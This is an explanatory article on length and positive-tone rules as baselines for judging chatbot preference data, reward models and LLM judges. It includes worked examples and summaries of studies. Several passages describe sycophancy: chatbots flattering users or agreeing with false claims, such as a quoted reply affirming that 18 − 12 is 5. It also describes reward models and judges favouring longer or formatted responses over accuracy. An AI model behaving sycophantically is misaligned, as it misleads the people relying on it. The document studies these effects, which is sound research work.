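# Length and positive tone as baselines for choosing among chatbot responses

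## Preference data, selectors and the two simple rules

Developers train and rank chatbots largely by having a person or a model compare two responses to the same prompt and record which is better. Two simple rules can also make this choice. The length rule always picks the longest response, and the positive-tone rule always picks the response with the highest score for positive tone. Both rules ignore what the responses mean, including whether they are true, but on many datasets each matches the recorded choice more often than chance.

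Suppose a user writes, "I think 1900 was a leap year. Is that right?" One chatbot replies: "No. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, and 1900 is not." Another replies: "What a great question, and how sharp of you to wonder about it! The calendar is full of delightful surprises, and this is one of my favourites. 1900 was not a leap year, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. Isn't that fascinating? I hope this helps, and I am always happy to explore more of these wonderful puzzles with you!"

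Both replies give the same correct answer for the same reason. The length rule picks the second, which has 72 words to the first's 22. The positive-tone rule also picks the second, because it contains words such as "great", "delightful" and "wonderful". If the user says which reply was better, the prompt, the two replies and the user's choice make a preference pair. If the user chooses the short reply, the pair is a conflict pair, meaning that the recorded choice goes against the rule.

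### Where preference pairs come from

Some pairs come from paid raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant wrote a prompt, received up to four responses from different language models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it. Four different ratings yield six preference pairs, and the gap between two ratings also shows how strong the preference was, which a simple choice would not. Because they were concerned about length, Kirk and colleagues instructed every model to stay within 50 words. The models often exceeded this limit. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed the data and found a median response of 57 words.

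Public voting produces pairs on a larger scale. The best-known site is Chatbot Arena, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes its procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two models side by side, and presses one of four buttons: one for each model, one for a tie, and one for when both answers are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway the vote. Votes from the last two buttons have no winner, so anyone who turns the votes into preference pairs has to drop these or treat them separately. The platform's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), announced the release of 100,000 votes.

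Other preference pairs are built without asking anyone to compare the two responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses 100,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as the chosen one, though voters may not have compared the two. In another of the paper's datasets, a model writes both responses, one of them after an added phrase such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the dataset automatically marks that response as the worse one.

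The cheapest source of preference data is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), the judge receives a question and two responses and must return A, B or tie, with its reasoning. The best-performing set-up cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, which largely explains why developers use judges where they once paid people.

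### Selectors and the Bradley–Terry model

A selector is anything that picks one response from two or more to the same prompt. The length rule is a selector, and so is an LLM judge or a person with a mouse. The selector that matters most in training is the reward model, a model that learns from preference pairs to give each response a score. Its usual mathematical form is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write R(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then

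P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(R(x, y₁)) / [exp(R(x, y₁)) + exp(R(x, y₂))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)))].

If a reward model gives the long reply about 1900 a score of 1.2 and the short one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted chance that a user chooses the long reply is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same chance, and equal scores would give 0.5.

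Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For this pair, the model gives the long reply a 0.69 probability of being chosen. Its loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37, if the user chose the long reply, and −ln 0.31, about 1.17, if the user chose the short one. The formula has no term for accuracy or any other reason behind a choice. If users chose the longer response in most of the training pairs, a score that rises with word count alone will lower the loss. Developers then train a chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, so whatever raises the score also shapes the chatbot's responses.

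The same formula is used to rank chatbots, with one score per chatbot instead of one per response. Arena, formerly LMArena, now runs the voting site and says it computes its leaderboard this way, partly because the model is easy to extend with features such as style. Its code, *Arena-Rank*, is public. The company also claims that its visitors' votes have changed how laboratories train models and which models they release. It has an interest in saying so, but laboratories do have an obvious reason to care about a public ranking.

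Selectors are also used after training, in best-of-N selection, where a chatbot generates N responses to one prompt and the system keeps the one the selector scores highest. The selector is usually a reward model or a judge. Singhal and colleagues tried the length rule instead, sampling eight responses and keeping the longest.

### Pairwise accuracy and the use of a baseline

The standard measure of a selector is its pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it picks the preferred response. Random choice gives an accuracy of 50% on average. The details of the calculation vary. Chen and colleagues leave out pairs with equal ratings. They compute accuracy for each participant and then average across participants, so that each participant counts equally regardless of how many responses they rated.

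A simple rule's coverage is the share of pairs on which it picks a response instead of calling a tie. In an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, the two responses differ in length in 960, so the length rule's coverage is 96%. If the longer response won in 576 of those 960 pairs, the rule is right on 60% of the pairs it decides and on 57.6% of all pairs. The other 384 pairs it decides are conflict pairs.

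Pairwise accuracy counts matches with a recorded choice, and people do not always choose the better response. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model several sets of instructions. Under pushback from a simulated user, the model answered 81.9% of questions correctly when told to put accuracy above agreement, and 59.6% with no special instructions. People who discussed policy or drafted emails with the more accurate version rated it as less respectful and less satisfying. The accuracy test and the ratings came from different conversations, so the study shows that approval fell as accuracy rose, but not that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) provides more direct evidence from clinical comparisons. Winning responses were systematically longer than losing ones, and preference was associated with lower scores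 on the safety-critical parts of the rubric. A selector with perfect pairwise accuracy on such data would reproduce the raters' mistakes as well as their good judgement.

A baseline is the score of a simple method, which a more elaborate method should beat before its added complexity gets any credit. A selector that can't beat a rule that ignores content, such as the length rule, hasn't shown that it uses content. Suppose a new reward model reaches 61% accuracy on the 960 decided pairs. This suggests some ability to recognize good responses when compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip, but very little when compared with the length rule's 60%.

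A selector that is no more accurate than the length rule may still be judging content. Two selectors can each be right on 60% of the pairs and still disagree on hundreds of them, which accuracy alone doesn't show. A selector that beats the length rule may be relying on some other surface feature. Soumik showed five judges pairs with identical content, one version in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and lists, and four of the five strongly favoured the formatted version.

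The make-up of the test set affects accuracy as much as the selector does. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines judges that compare answers to questions about images and tend to favour the more informative answer. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but fell to slightly above random guessing when the researchers raised that share to half.

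### Length, tone, praise and agreement

The long reply about 1900 was wordier and warmer than the short one, and it also complimented the user. Real responses mix these properties too, so it is easy to credit one property with another's effect. The two rules respond to only some of them. The table starts with a plain seven-word reply, "No, 1900 was not a leap year," changes one property at a time, and shows how each rule chooses between the plain reply and the changed one.

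| Property changed | New reply | Length rule | Positive-tone rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | "No, 1900 was not a leap year, which is to say that it had 365 days." | picks the new reply | tie |
| Positive tone | "No, and the rule is a joy." | tie | picks the new reply |
| Praise of the user | "No, but you are a brilliant thinker." | tie | picks the new reply |
| Agreement with the user | "Yes, 1900 was indeed a leap year." | tie | depends on whether the scorer counts "yes" as a positive word |

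Positive tone is cheerful or warm wording about any subject. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise more narrowly, as positive evaluation of the user's attributes, performance or products. "I understand why you feel that way" is kind, but it is not praise because it evaluates nothing. Praise nearly always raises a tone score, but plenty of positive text contains no praise, so a match with the positive-tone rule does not show whether the winning response was cheerful or flattering. A tone score also cannot separate deserved praise from excessive praise. In an example from Vennemeyer and colleagues, a child and a mathematics professor both solve 5 + 5, and the same congratulations would suit the child but look like flattery to the professor.

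Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, covers both praise for the user and agreement with a false claim. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, an earlier paper by the same group (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), gives an example in which a user asserts that 18 − 12 is 5 and a model answers, "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5." This answer contains both behaviours, but either could occur alone. The researchers found that they could strengthen one behaviour by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, while leaving the other almost unchanged. Most of their test material was simple arithmetic and short factual claims, though checks on freer conversations gave a similar result.

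People also react separately to a chatbot's tone and to its agreement with them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 participants discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either adapted its position to theirs or kept a balanced one. Adapting raised trust when the chatbot was neutral in tone and lowered it when the chatbot was complimentary. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) varied agreement while holding tone constant. Its chatbots had identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, and differed only in how they responded to participants' views.

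A warm tone alone may not count as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts, who consistently called flattery and unwarranted praise sycophantic but disagreed about responses that showed deference only through tone or softened criticism. High accuracy for the positive-tone rule is therefore weak evidence that raters reward sycophancy.

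### Tendency and bias

When the chosen responses in a dataset are longer on average than the rejected ones, the data show a tendency. This tendency may have a good cause, such as longer responses containing more of what people asked for. A bias, by contrast, is a preference that remains when quality is equal. *AudioJudge* (2025) defines verbosity bias this way, as "preferring longer responses when content is otherwise equal".

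The literature often fails to distinguish a tendency from a bias. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that chosen responses are slightly longer than rejected ones and calls this a "length-related bias in human preferences". The comparison does not hold quality equal, so it establishes only a tendency. The same is true of its finding that chosen responses are slightly more positive in tone.

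Soumik's experiment shows that preferring longer responses can be a bias or good judgement, depending on whether the longer response is better. He built 50 pairs in which one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. He scored each judge by the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer response minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for brevity. In another 25 pairs, he cut one response off partway, which made the longer response better, and every judge picked the longer one at least 88% of the time.

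Some researchers measure length bias using existing preference pairs. They take a judge's accuracy on pairs where people chose the longer response and subtract its accuracy on pairs where people chose the shorter one, an approach that goes back to *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023). The length rule gets the maximum score of 1 because it is always right on the first group and always wrong on the second. This measure treats human choices as correct, so a judge that always agrees with people who overvalue length shows no bias. A judge with no length bias can also show a gap if the pairs where people chose the shorter response are harder to judge.

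It is difficult to find or create responses that differ in length but not in quality. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that padding a response may alter its fluency or style even when it adds no information, while separately written responses are hard to match for quality. *AudioJudge* avoids editing responses by using pairs that people had rated as ties and whose transcripts differed by at least five tokens (words or pieces of words). All the judges it tested still tended to favour the longer response. However, ratings can miss small differences in quality, so some of the longer responses may have been slightly better.

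## Building the length rule and the positive-tone rule

Both rules should run only on the text the person or judge saw when choosing, and a stored conversation often contains more. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's chatbot comparison site. In 11.2% of the conversations, the user kept chatting after voting, so the researchers discarded every later message. They also deleted the hidden reasoning that some models write before an answer, because some records stored it in the same field as the answer.

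### Measuring length

The length rule needs a unit. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, counts characters, including Markdown symbols, so putting a word in bold adds four characters. Chen and colleagues count words, and analyses of arena votes usually count tokens.

Which response is longer can depend on the unit. "Photosynthesis converts electromagnetic radiation." has 4 words and 50 characters, while "It is how a leaf can use the sun." has 9 words and 33 characters. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same tokenizer should be used for both responses.

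The length rule only has to know which count is larger. A baseline that uses the size of the gap also needs a way to express it. The simplest is the raw difference, length A − length B. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena divides this by the total:

relative length difference = (length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

If response A has 20 tokens and response B has 40, dividing the difference in length by the total gives −20/60, or −0.33. If A has 500 and B has 520, it gives −20/1020, or −0.02. The raw difference is −20 in both pairs, although B is twice as long as A in the first and only 4% longer in the second.

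The logarithmic difference, ln(length A) − ln(length B), also depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. The relative difference equals tanh(½ ln(length A / length B)), and the tanh function flattens out at −1 and 1. The two measures are therefore nearly proportional for small gaps but diverge when one response is many times longer than the other.

| Tokens, A and B | Raw difference | Logarithmic difference | Relative difference |
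| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 and 20 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 520 and 500 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 and 500 | 500 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 500 and 50 | 450 | 2.30 | 0.82 |

Using the logarithm of length makes results easy to state per doubling. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of LLM judges on medical questions, reports that answers ranked 1.31 places better per doubling of length on one of its two tasks. The logarithm also gives each response its own score, which best-of-N selection needs, whereas the relative difference in length is defined only for a pair of responses.

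Some evidence suggests that raw length differences fit votes badly. Zilinskas and colleagues measured raw token differences in standard deviations. A difference of one standard deviation went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among answers shorter than the median, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer answers. A single weight on the raw difference averages over these two cases. A few very long responses can also dominate a fit to raw differences, and the researchers capped each difference at the 1st and 99th percentiles for most of their models.

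AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark that uses an LLM judge, instead divides the raw length difference by the standard deviation of all such differences and applies tanh, according to LMSYS. This limits the effect of extreme differences, but comparing 20 tokens with 40 still gives the same result as comparing 500 with 520.

### Measuring tone

Tone has no natural unit, and the four common measures pick up different things.

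VADER is a sentiment scorer that works from a word list. Each listed word has a positive or negative value, and VADER adds up the values in a text, with adjustments for neighbouring words such as "very" and "not". The version in NLTK, a Python library for processing language, then converts the sum s to a score between −1 and 1:

score = s / √(s² + 15)

A sum of 4 gives 0.72, a sum of 8 gives 0.90, and a sum of 40 gives 0.995. Long responses usually contain more positive words than short ones, so many of them score close to 1, and the positive-tone rule can turn into a second length rule. VaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* recommends the score as a measure for "a given sentence", but a chatbot response may have thirty. Averaging the sentence scores removes much of the problem, but a single very positive opening line then counts for little in a long response.

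VADER's score also depends on the topic of a response, not just its tone. A flat description of a wedding contains "love", "happy" and "celebrate", which raise the score, while a kind reply about a bereavement contains "death" and "grief", which lower it. Comparing two responses to the same prompt helps, because both will mention the wedding, but the one that says more about it will still tend to score higher. VaderSentiment describes the tool as specifically attuned to social media, and most chatbot answers don't resemble social media posts.

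A count of validation phrases comes closer to measuring manner. The list that Chen and colleagues used includes "great question", "you are right", "thank you for sharing" and "I am happy to". They take the logarithm of one plus the count, so the first phrase adds more to the score than the fifth. The count doesn't depend on the topic, but it misses any wording that the list's author did not think of. In the long reply about 1900, it would include "What a great question" but miss "how sharp of you to wonder about it". It would also miss "I am always happy to", because "always" interrupts the phrase. And it would count "absolutely not" as validation, because "absolutely" is on the list.

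Counting emoji takes even less computation, but it misses warmth expressed in words. It also counts every emoji as cheerful. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the sample answer for the most positive tone class includes a broken heart, and many chatbots use warning signs and red crosses as bullet points.

The most flexible measure is an LLM classifier. LMArena gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the full conversation and asked it to label the chatbot's tone as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. The prompt defines each class ("very positive" is "Extremely enthusiastic, excited, highly encouraging, very cheerful") and includes an instruction to ignore the user's messages and the positivity of the content. This instruction is meant to keep a flatly written answer about a wedding from being labeled positive. Checking a few dozen flatly written answers about cheerful subjects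 by hand would test whether the classifier follows it.

Unlike the simple counts, a classifier like this uses the content of a response, so a baseline built on it no longer strictly ignores meaning. It may also mistake disagreement for negative tone. LMArena's sample answers for the two negative classes both correct the user. One says there was no need to specify that Sally is a girl, and the other says that a question about Egypt crossing the Golden Gate Bridge is nonsense. If the classifier counts corrections as negative tone, the positive-tone rule will partly reward agreement.

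For a baseline, it is safer to pick one tone measure before looking at the choices, because results from several measures used together can be hard to interpret. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated which features count for more or less in LLM judges' judgments than in people's, and it included several sentiment measures. For the judge GPT-4.1-nano on one benchmark, the coefficient was −0.31 for "positive sentiment" and +0.27 for "compound sentiment", where a negative sign means that the feature counted for more in people's judgments. Opposite signs are common when overlapping measures are in the same regression.

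### Ties and coverage

Two long responses rarely have the same number of tokens, so the length rule can nearly always pick one. Tone labels are much coarser. Suppose 60% of responses are neutral, 30% positive, 5% very positive and 5% negative. If the two labels in a pair were independent, the chance of a tie would be 0.60² + 0.30² + 0.05² + 0.05², or about 46%. Responses to the same prompt probably resemble each other in tone, which would make ties more common. Phrase and emoji counts also tie often, because most responses contain none.

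Accuracy then depends on how the analyst scores ties. Let c be the coverage, the share of pairs the rule decides, and a the accuracy on those pairs. Leaving out ties gives a, counting them as errors gives c × a, and counting each as half right gives c × a + (1 − c)/2. Half credit matches the expected score from breaking ties with a coin flip, so it puts rules with different coverage on the same scale. If a report gives c, a and the tie rule, readers can calculate the other figures.

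The choice of tie rule can change the measured accuracy by several percentage points. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether a small classifier could predict people's choices from a language model's internal activations. The pairs came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where the two conversations in a pair differ only in the final reply. An earlier version of the paper cut off the ends of long conversations, which made the two texts identical in 8.1% of the test pairs. The classifier gave identical texts the same score, and the evaluation counted every tie as an error. The reported accuracy was 56.5%. It was 61.5% on the pairs that still differed, and 60.6% over all pairs with half credit for ties.

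Zilinskas and colleagues drop votes that the user called a tie. Maia Polo and colleagues keep them as a third outcome between a win for A and a win for B, which uses more of the data but requires a model with three outcomes. The length rule would almost never predict a tie, so most baselines use only the votes with a winner.

### A fitted baseline from length and tone

The two rules can contradict each other, and neither takes account of how big a difference is. A stronger baseline combines them in a logistic regression:

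P(A chosen) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w_L × ΔL + w_T × ΔT))]

Here ΔL is the difference in length between A and B, ΔT is the difference in tone, and the weights w_L and w_T are estimated from the data. The baseline picks A if the probability is above 0.5. If ΔL is the difference in log length, this is a Bradley–Terry reward model whose only inputs are each response's length and tone.

As in Kirin, the formula has no constant term, so swapping A and B exactly reverses the verdict. A constant would let the model learn a preference for whichever response comes first. Many datasets list the chosen response first, and on such data a model with a constant can score 100% without using either response. This kind of error affected a neural network in Kirin's earlier version, which appeared to be 94.9% accurate when the preferred reply always came first and 19.2% accurate when it came second. Averaged over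 both orders, it was 64.7% accurate. For the same reason, anyone who rescales ΔL and ΔT should divide by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean, which would bring the constant back in.

The weights should be fitted on one part of the data and accuracy measured on another, with all pairs from the same prompt kept in the same part. Most PRISM responses appear in several pairs, so a random split of pairs would put some of the same responses in both parts. Maia Polo and colleagues kept each BigGen Bench task instance, with its four responses, entirely in either the training set or the test set. Chen and colleagues split by participant and also calculated the feature scaling from the training participants alone.

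A two-weight model can't memorize much, so leakage would raise its score only slightly. Leakage can raise the score of a learned selector with thousands of weights much more. One of Kirin's classifiers scored 84.5% when mirror images of its training pairs were in the test set, and 61.5% in the corrected evaluation. A fair comparison requires testing the baseline and the selector on the same held-out pairs, so the split has to be strict enough for the selector.

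A baseline for judging selectors should also be fitted without the chatbots' names or the test votes. Zilinskas and colleagues report 63.5% accuracy for a model with five formatting features, but the model's inputs also include which of 116 chatbots wrote each response, and the researchers scored it on the votes they had fitted it to. This suits their purpose, which is to adjust a ranking.

More flexible models can make the baseline slightly more accurate. Chen and colleagues used a larger set of features, including which model wrote each response, and found that a logistic regression on pairs was 0.35 percentage points more accurate than a linear model of the ratings. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, added another 0.76 points. The two-weight version is enough for most purposes, and anyone can check it by hand.

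### Ten pairs, worked through

The ten pairs below are invented. Tone runs from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive), and ΔT is A's tone label minus B's. Suppose a fit on other prompts gave weights of 2.0 for the relative length difference and 0.4 for each step of tone. In pair 3, A is longer by a relative difference of 0.02 and one step less positive, so its score is 2.0 × 0.02 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.36. The estimated chance that the user chooses A is 1 / (1 + e^0.36), or 0.41, so the baseline picks B.

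| Pair | Words, A / B | Relative length difference | Tone, A / B | User chose | Length rule | Positive-tone rule | Fitted baseline (chance of A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 120 / 60 | +0.33 | 0 / 0 | A | A, right | tie | A, right (0.66) |
| 2 | 20 / 40 | −0.33 | 0 / +1 | B | B, right | B, right | B, right (0.26) |
| 3 | 520 / 500 | +0.02 | 0 / +1 | B | A, wrong | B, right | B, right (0.41) |
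| 4 | 200 / 300 | −0.20 | +1 / +1 | A | B, wrong | tie | B, wrong (0.40) |
| 5 | 80 / 80 | 0 | +1 / 0 | A | tie | A, right | A, right (0.60) |
| 6 | 150 / 50 | +0.50 | 0 / +1 | A | A, right | B, wrong | A, right (0.65) |
| 7 | 90 / 110 | −0.10 | 0 / 0 | B | B, right | tie | B, right (0.45) |
| 8 | 240 / 160 | +0.20 | +2 / 0 | B | A, wrong | A, wrong | A, wrong (0.77) |
| 9 | 60 / 140 | −0.40 | 0 / 0 | B | B, right | tie | B, right (0.31) |
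| 10 | 330 / 270 | +0.10 | +1 / +1 | A | A, right | tie | A, right (0.55) |

The scores under each tie rule are as follows.

| Baseline | Coverage | Accuracy on decided pairs | Ties count as half right | Ties count as errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length rule | 90% | 67% (6 of 9) | 65% | 60% |
| Positive-tone rule | 50% | 60% (3 of 5) | 55% | 30% |
| Fitted baseline | 100% | 80% (8 of 10) | 80% | 80% |

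On the four pairs that both the length rule and the positive-tone rule decide (2, 3, 6 and 8), each rule is right twice. The positive-tone rule's accuracy is slightly lower than the length rule's when each is scored on all the pairs it decides, and very low if ties count as errors. When two rules differ in coverage, their accuracies on decided pairs describe different sets of pairs, so a direct comparison should use the pairs they share.

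The fitted baseline does better than the length rule on pairs 3 and 5, where the lengths are equal or nearly equal and tone decides the choice. Its choice in pair 3 depends on measuring length differences relatively. If it used raw differences, with a weight that left pair 2's score unchanged, the 20 extra words in pair 3 would outweigh the tone difference and the baseline would wrongly pick A. A selector that got 70% on these pairs would beat both simple rules but lose to the fitted baseline. With only ten pairs, though, each choice is worth ten percentage points, so a real comparison needs hundreds or thousands of pairs.

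A small sample can reverse the direction of a rule. In the 500 pairs used for Kirin's first version, the rejected replies were longer on average, but in the full test set of 8,552 pairs, people preferred the longer reply slightly more than half the time. Kirin now uses the training pairs to determine whether the rule should pick the longer or the shorter reply. The plain length rule's direction is fixed, so it can score below 50%.

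### Choices that spoil a baseline

Some datasets contain responses that stop partway. Chen and colleagues found that 12.9% of the PRISM responses they analysed end mid-sentence because the models had hit an output limit. Such a limit tends to cut off the response that would have been longer, and a reader may then reject it for being unfinished. The length rule loses accuracy on these pairs even if the reader likes long answers. Checking for missing final punctuation finds most of the cut-off responses, and comparing the rule's accuracy with and without these pairs shows how much they affect it.

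Asking models to be brief reduces the differences in length between responses but doesn't remove them. *RECOM* (2026), a study of answers to Reddit questions, told every model to stay under 50 words, and their average lengths still ranged from 11.9 to 32.8 words. In data like this, a response is often longer only because its model tends to write more, so the length rule partly picks between models. The rule's accuracy on such data is weak evidence of its accuracy on responses with no word limit, and anyone who reports it should also give the limit and the spread of lengths.

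The way a dataset is built can also tie length to quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares outputs that were deliberately made to differ in quality, and the longer output was the better one in 99.3% of comparisons. On such data, whether a selector beats the length rule doesn't show whether it uses the content.

Code and tables distort both measures. A character or token count includes all the dashes and vertical bars in a Markdown table, which the reader sees as thin lines. In code, a sentiment list counts ordinary commands such as "kill" and "abort" as negative words. It is best to remove code blocks before scoring tone and to report length with and without them.

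Both rules make more errors when the data mixes languages. An English word list scores most French text near zero, but it counts the French *pain* (bread) as negative and the German *Gift* (poison) as positive. Word counts that rely on spaces fail on Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, and a tokenizer built mainly for English uses more tokens for the same content in many other languages. These errors partly cancel when both responses are in the same language, but not when one model answers in the user's language and the other in English, so those pairs need to be counted separately.

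## How often the two rules match recorded preferences

On public preference datasets, the length rule typically matches 55% to 63% of the recorded choices. There is no comparable figure for the positive-tone rule, because researchers have mostly measured how tone relates to preference, not how often the rule matches people's choices. In PRISM and HH-RLHF, that relation is close to zero. Because people do not always make the same choice twice, a score such as 60% is hard to judge without knowing the highest score a rule could achieve.

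### The length rule, dataset by dataset

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues examined whether preference data favour long responses before any reward model learns from them. They calculated the length rule's pairwise accuracy, which they called "length heuristic agreement", on three datasets. In WebGPT, human annotators chose between long answers to open-ended questions. The other two datasets were the Stack Exchange pairs and RLCD, in which a model was instructed to write the worse responses. The researchers also trained a reward model for each dataset, starting from Llama-7B, a small language model of that time.

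A similar figure exists for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that the chosen response had more tokens in 58% of a test set of about 5,000 pairs from the dataset. This is the length rule's accuracy if ties count as errors.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs | Length rule | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
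| WebGPT | human annotators | 19,600 | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Stack Exchange | upvotes | 100,000 | 59.6% | 70% |
| RLCD | automatic, from the wording of the prompt | 40,000 | 63.1% | 80% |
| HH-RLHF, test set of Zhao and colleagues | human raters | about 5,000 | 58% | 70.1% (Qwen), 66.4% (Gemma) |

Chance alone can't explain these scores. Even for the smallest set, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so 58% is more than ten standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. But the highest score, for RLCD, doesn't measure agreement with human preferences, because nobody compared the responses in that set. The score may be high because a model instructed to be unhelpful writes less.

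The length rule requires no training, and its margin over chance is 40% to 50% of the reward model's. On WebGPT, the rule is 5.7 points above 50% and the reward model is 11.5 points above it, so the rule's margin is about half as large. The fraction is 48% on Stack Exchange and 44% on RLCD. On HH-RLHF, it is 40% for the Qwen reward model and 49% for the Gemma one.

The length rule and the reward models may be right on different pairs, so it doesn't follow that length accounts for half of what these models learned. There is some sign of overlap, since the WebGPT reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6% when Singhal and colleagues balanced its training data for length. The comparison is approximate, because the length figures describe the preference data as a whole while the reward-model figures come from evaluation pairs. The reward models are also small by current standards, and a better one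 would widen the gap on the same pairs because the length rule's score is fixed.

### What people rewarded in PRISM

The most detailed evidence on both length and tone comes from Chen and colleagues' reanalysis of PRISM. It covers 29,347 responses from 21 language models, which 1,396 people rated in the first turn of 7,978 conversations. About 39% of the conversations were on a topic of the participant's choice, and the rest were about the participant's values or a controversial subject.

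Before these conversations, the participants had rated how much various qualities of a response mattered to them, from 0 to 100. The study uses the seven qualities that also appeared in a questionnaire after each conversation, including being factual, helpful, creative and safe. The researchers used a simple text measure as a stand-in for each quality, such as the number of caution phrases for safety. They added five features that the survey had not asked about: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, validation phrases and refusal language.

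They then fitted a model of the ratings:

rating = conversation effect + Σ (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

The conversation effect removes everything that responses in the same conversation share, such as the difficulty of the prompt and how generously the participant tends to rate. The model effect removes the average popularity of the chatbot that wrote the response, and the position effect removes any advantage from where the response appeared on the screen. Each weight is therefore the difference in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, among responses to the same prompt and with the other features held constant.

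| Feature | Rating points per standard deviation |
| --- | --- |
| Length (logarithm of word count) | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Similarity to the participant's description of themselves | +0.83 |
| Phrases that mark different viewpoints | +0.65 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.19 |
| Validation phrases | +0.09 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
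| Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Density of numbers and names | −0.51 |
| Refusal language | −2.14 |

Length has the largest weight of the twelve, with a standard error of 0.31. Its effect on any single choice is still modest, because one standard deviation of length corresponds to about a tenth of the typical 52-point gap between the highest and lowest ratings in a conversation.

The two tone features have almost no weight. The coefficient for length is 29 times that for positive sentiment and about 60 times that for validation phrases. Chen and colleagues report standard errors of 0.16 to 0.31 for other features. If those for the tone features are similar, neither tone coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero.

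This is evidence against a strong preference for positive tone in PRISM, but it doesn't show how well the positive-tone rule would score. The weights hold the chatbot constant, so if people liked one chatbot because it was cheerful, that preference would be counted in the model effect, not in the weights. PRISM's responses are also short, which leaves little room for praise. The chatbots date from late 2023, and newer ones may differ more in tone.

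The weight of length depended on the conversation. It rose by 1.38 points for each standard-deviation increase in prompt length, and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in those on a topic the participant chose. The length rule may therefore score higher on a dataset with many long prompts than on one of quick questions, even if the same people label both.

The effect of length on ratings also varied from person to person. When the researchers put all participants' ratings on a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the individual weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people have a negative weight, meaning they rate shorter responses higher when other features are equal. The length rule will be wrong more often than right for some of them.

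The relative importance that participants gave to the seven qualities did not detectably predict how much they rewarded length or how they responded to the matching text measures. The weight of a matching measure changed by an average of 0.09 points per standard deviation of stated importance, with a standard error of 0.08. However, people who put a quality high on their list gave higher ratings to chatbots that other participants had found strong on that quality.

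Comments about specific responses were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter responses in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Using search rules, the researchers found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, and 7% for a shorter one. Both shares are underestimates because the rules caught only about a fifth of the requests a human coder would have identified. The shares also come from PRISM, whose responses were short, so the balance could easily be different for today's longer answers.

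### Why 65.8% is not the length rule's score

Chen and colleagues tested how well these features predict choices by combining them into one pooled model, which uses the same weights for everyone. It ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. This is higher than any length-rule score in the table of datasets above, but the model uses nearly all the text features, along with the chatbot's identity and the response's position, rather than length alone.

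Much of the pooled model's accuracy probably comes from differences in how much people generally liked each of the 21 chatbots. Chatbot identity and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the five features that the survey had left out, including length and the two tone features, raised this to 23.1%, and adding all twelve features raised it to 25.6%.

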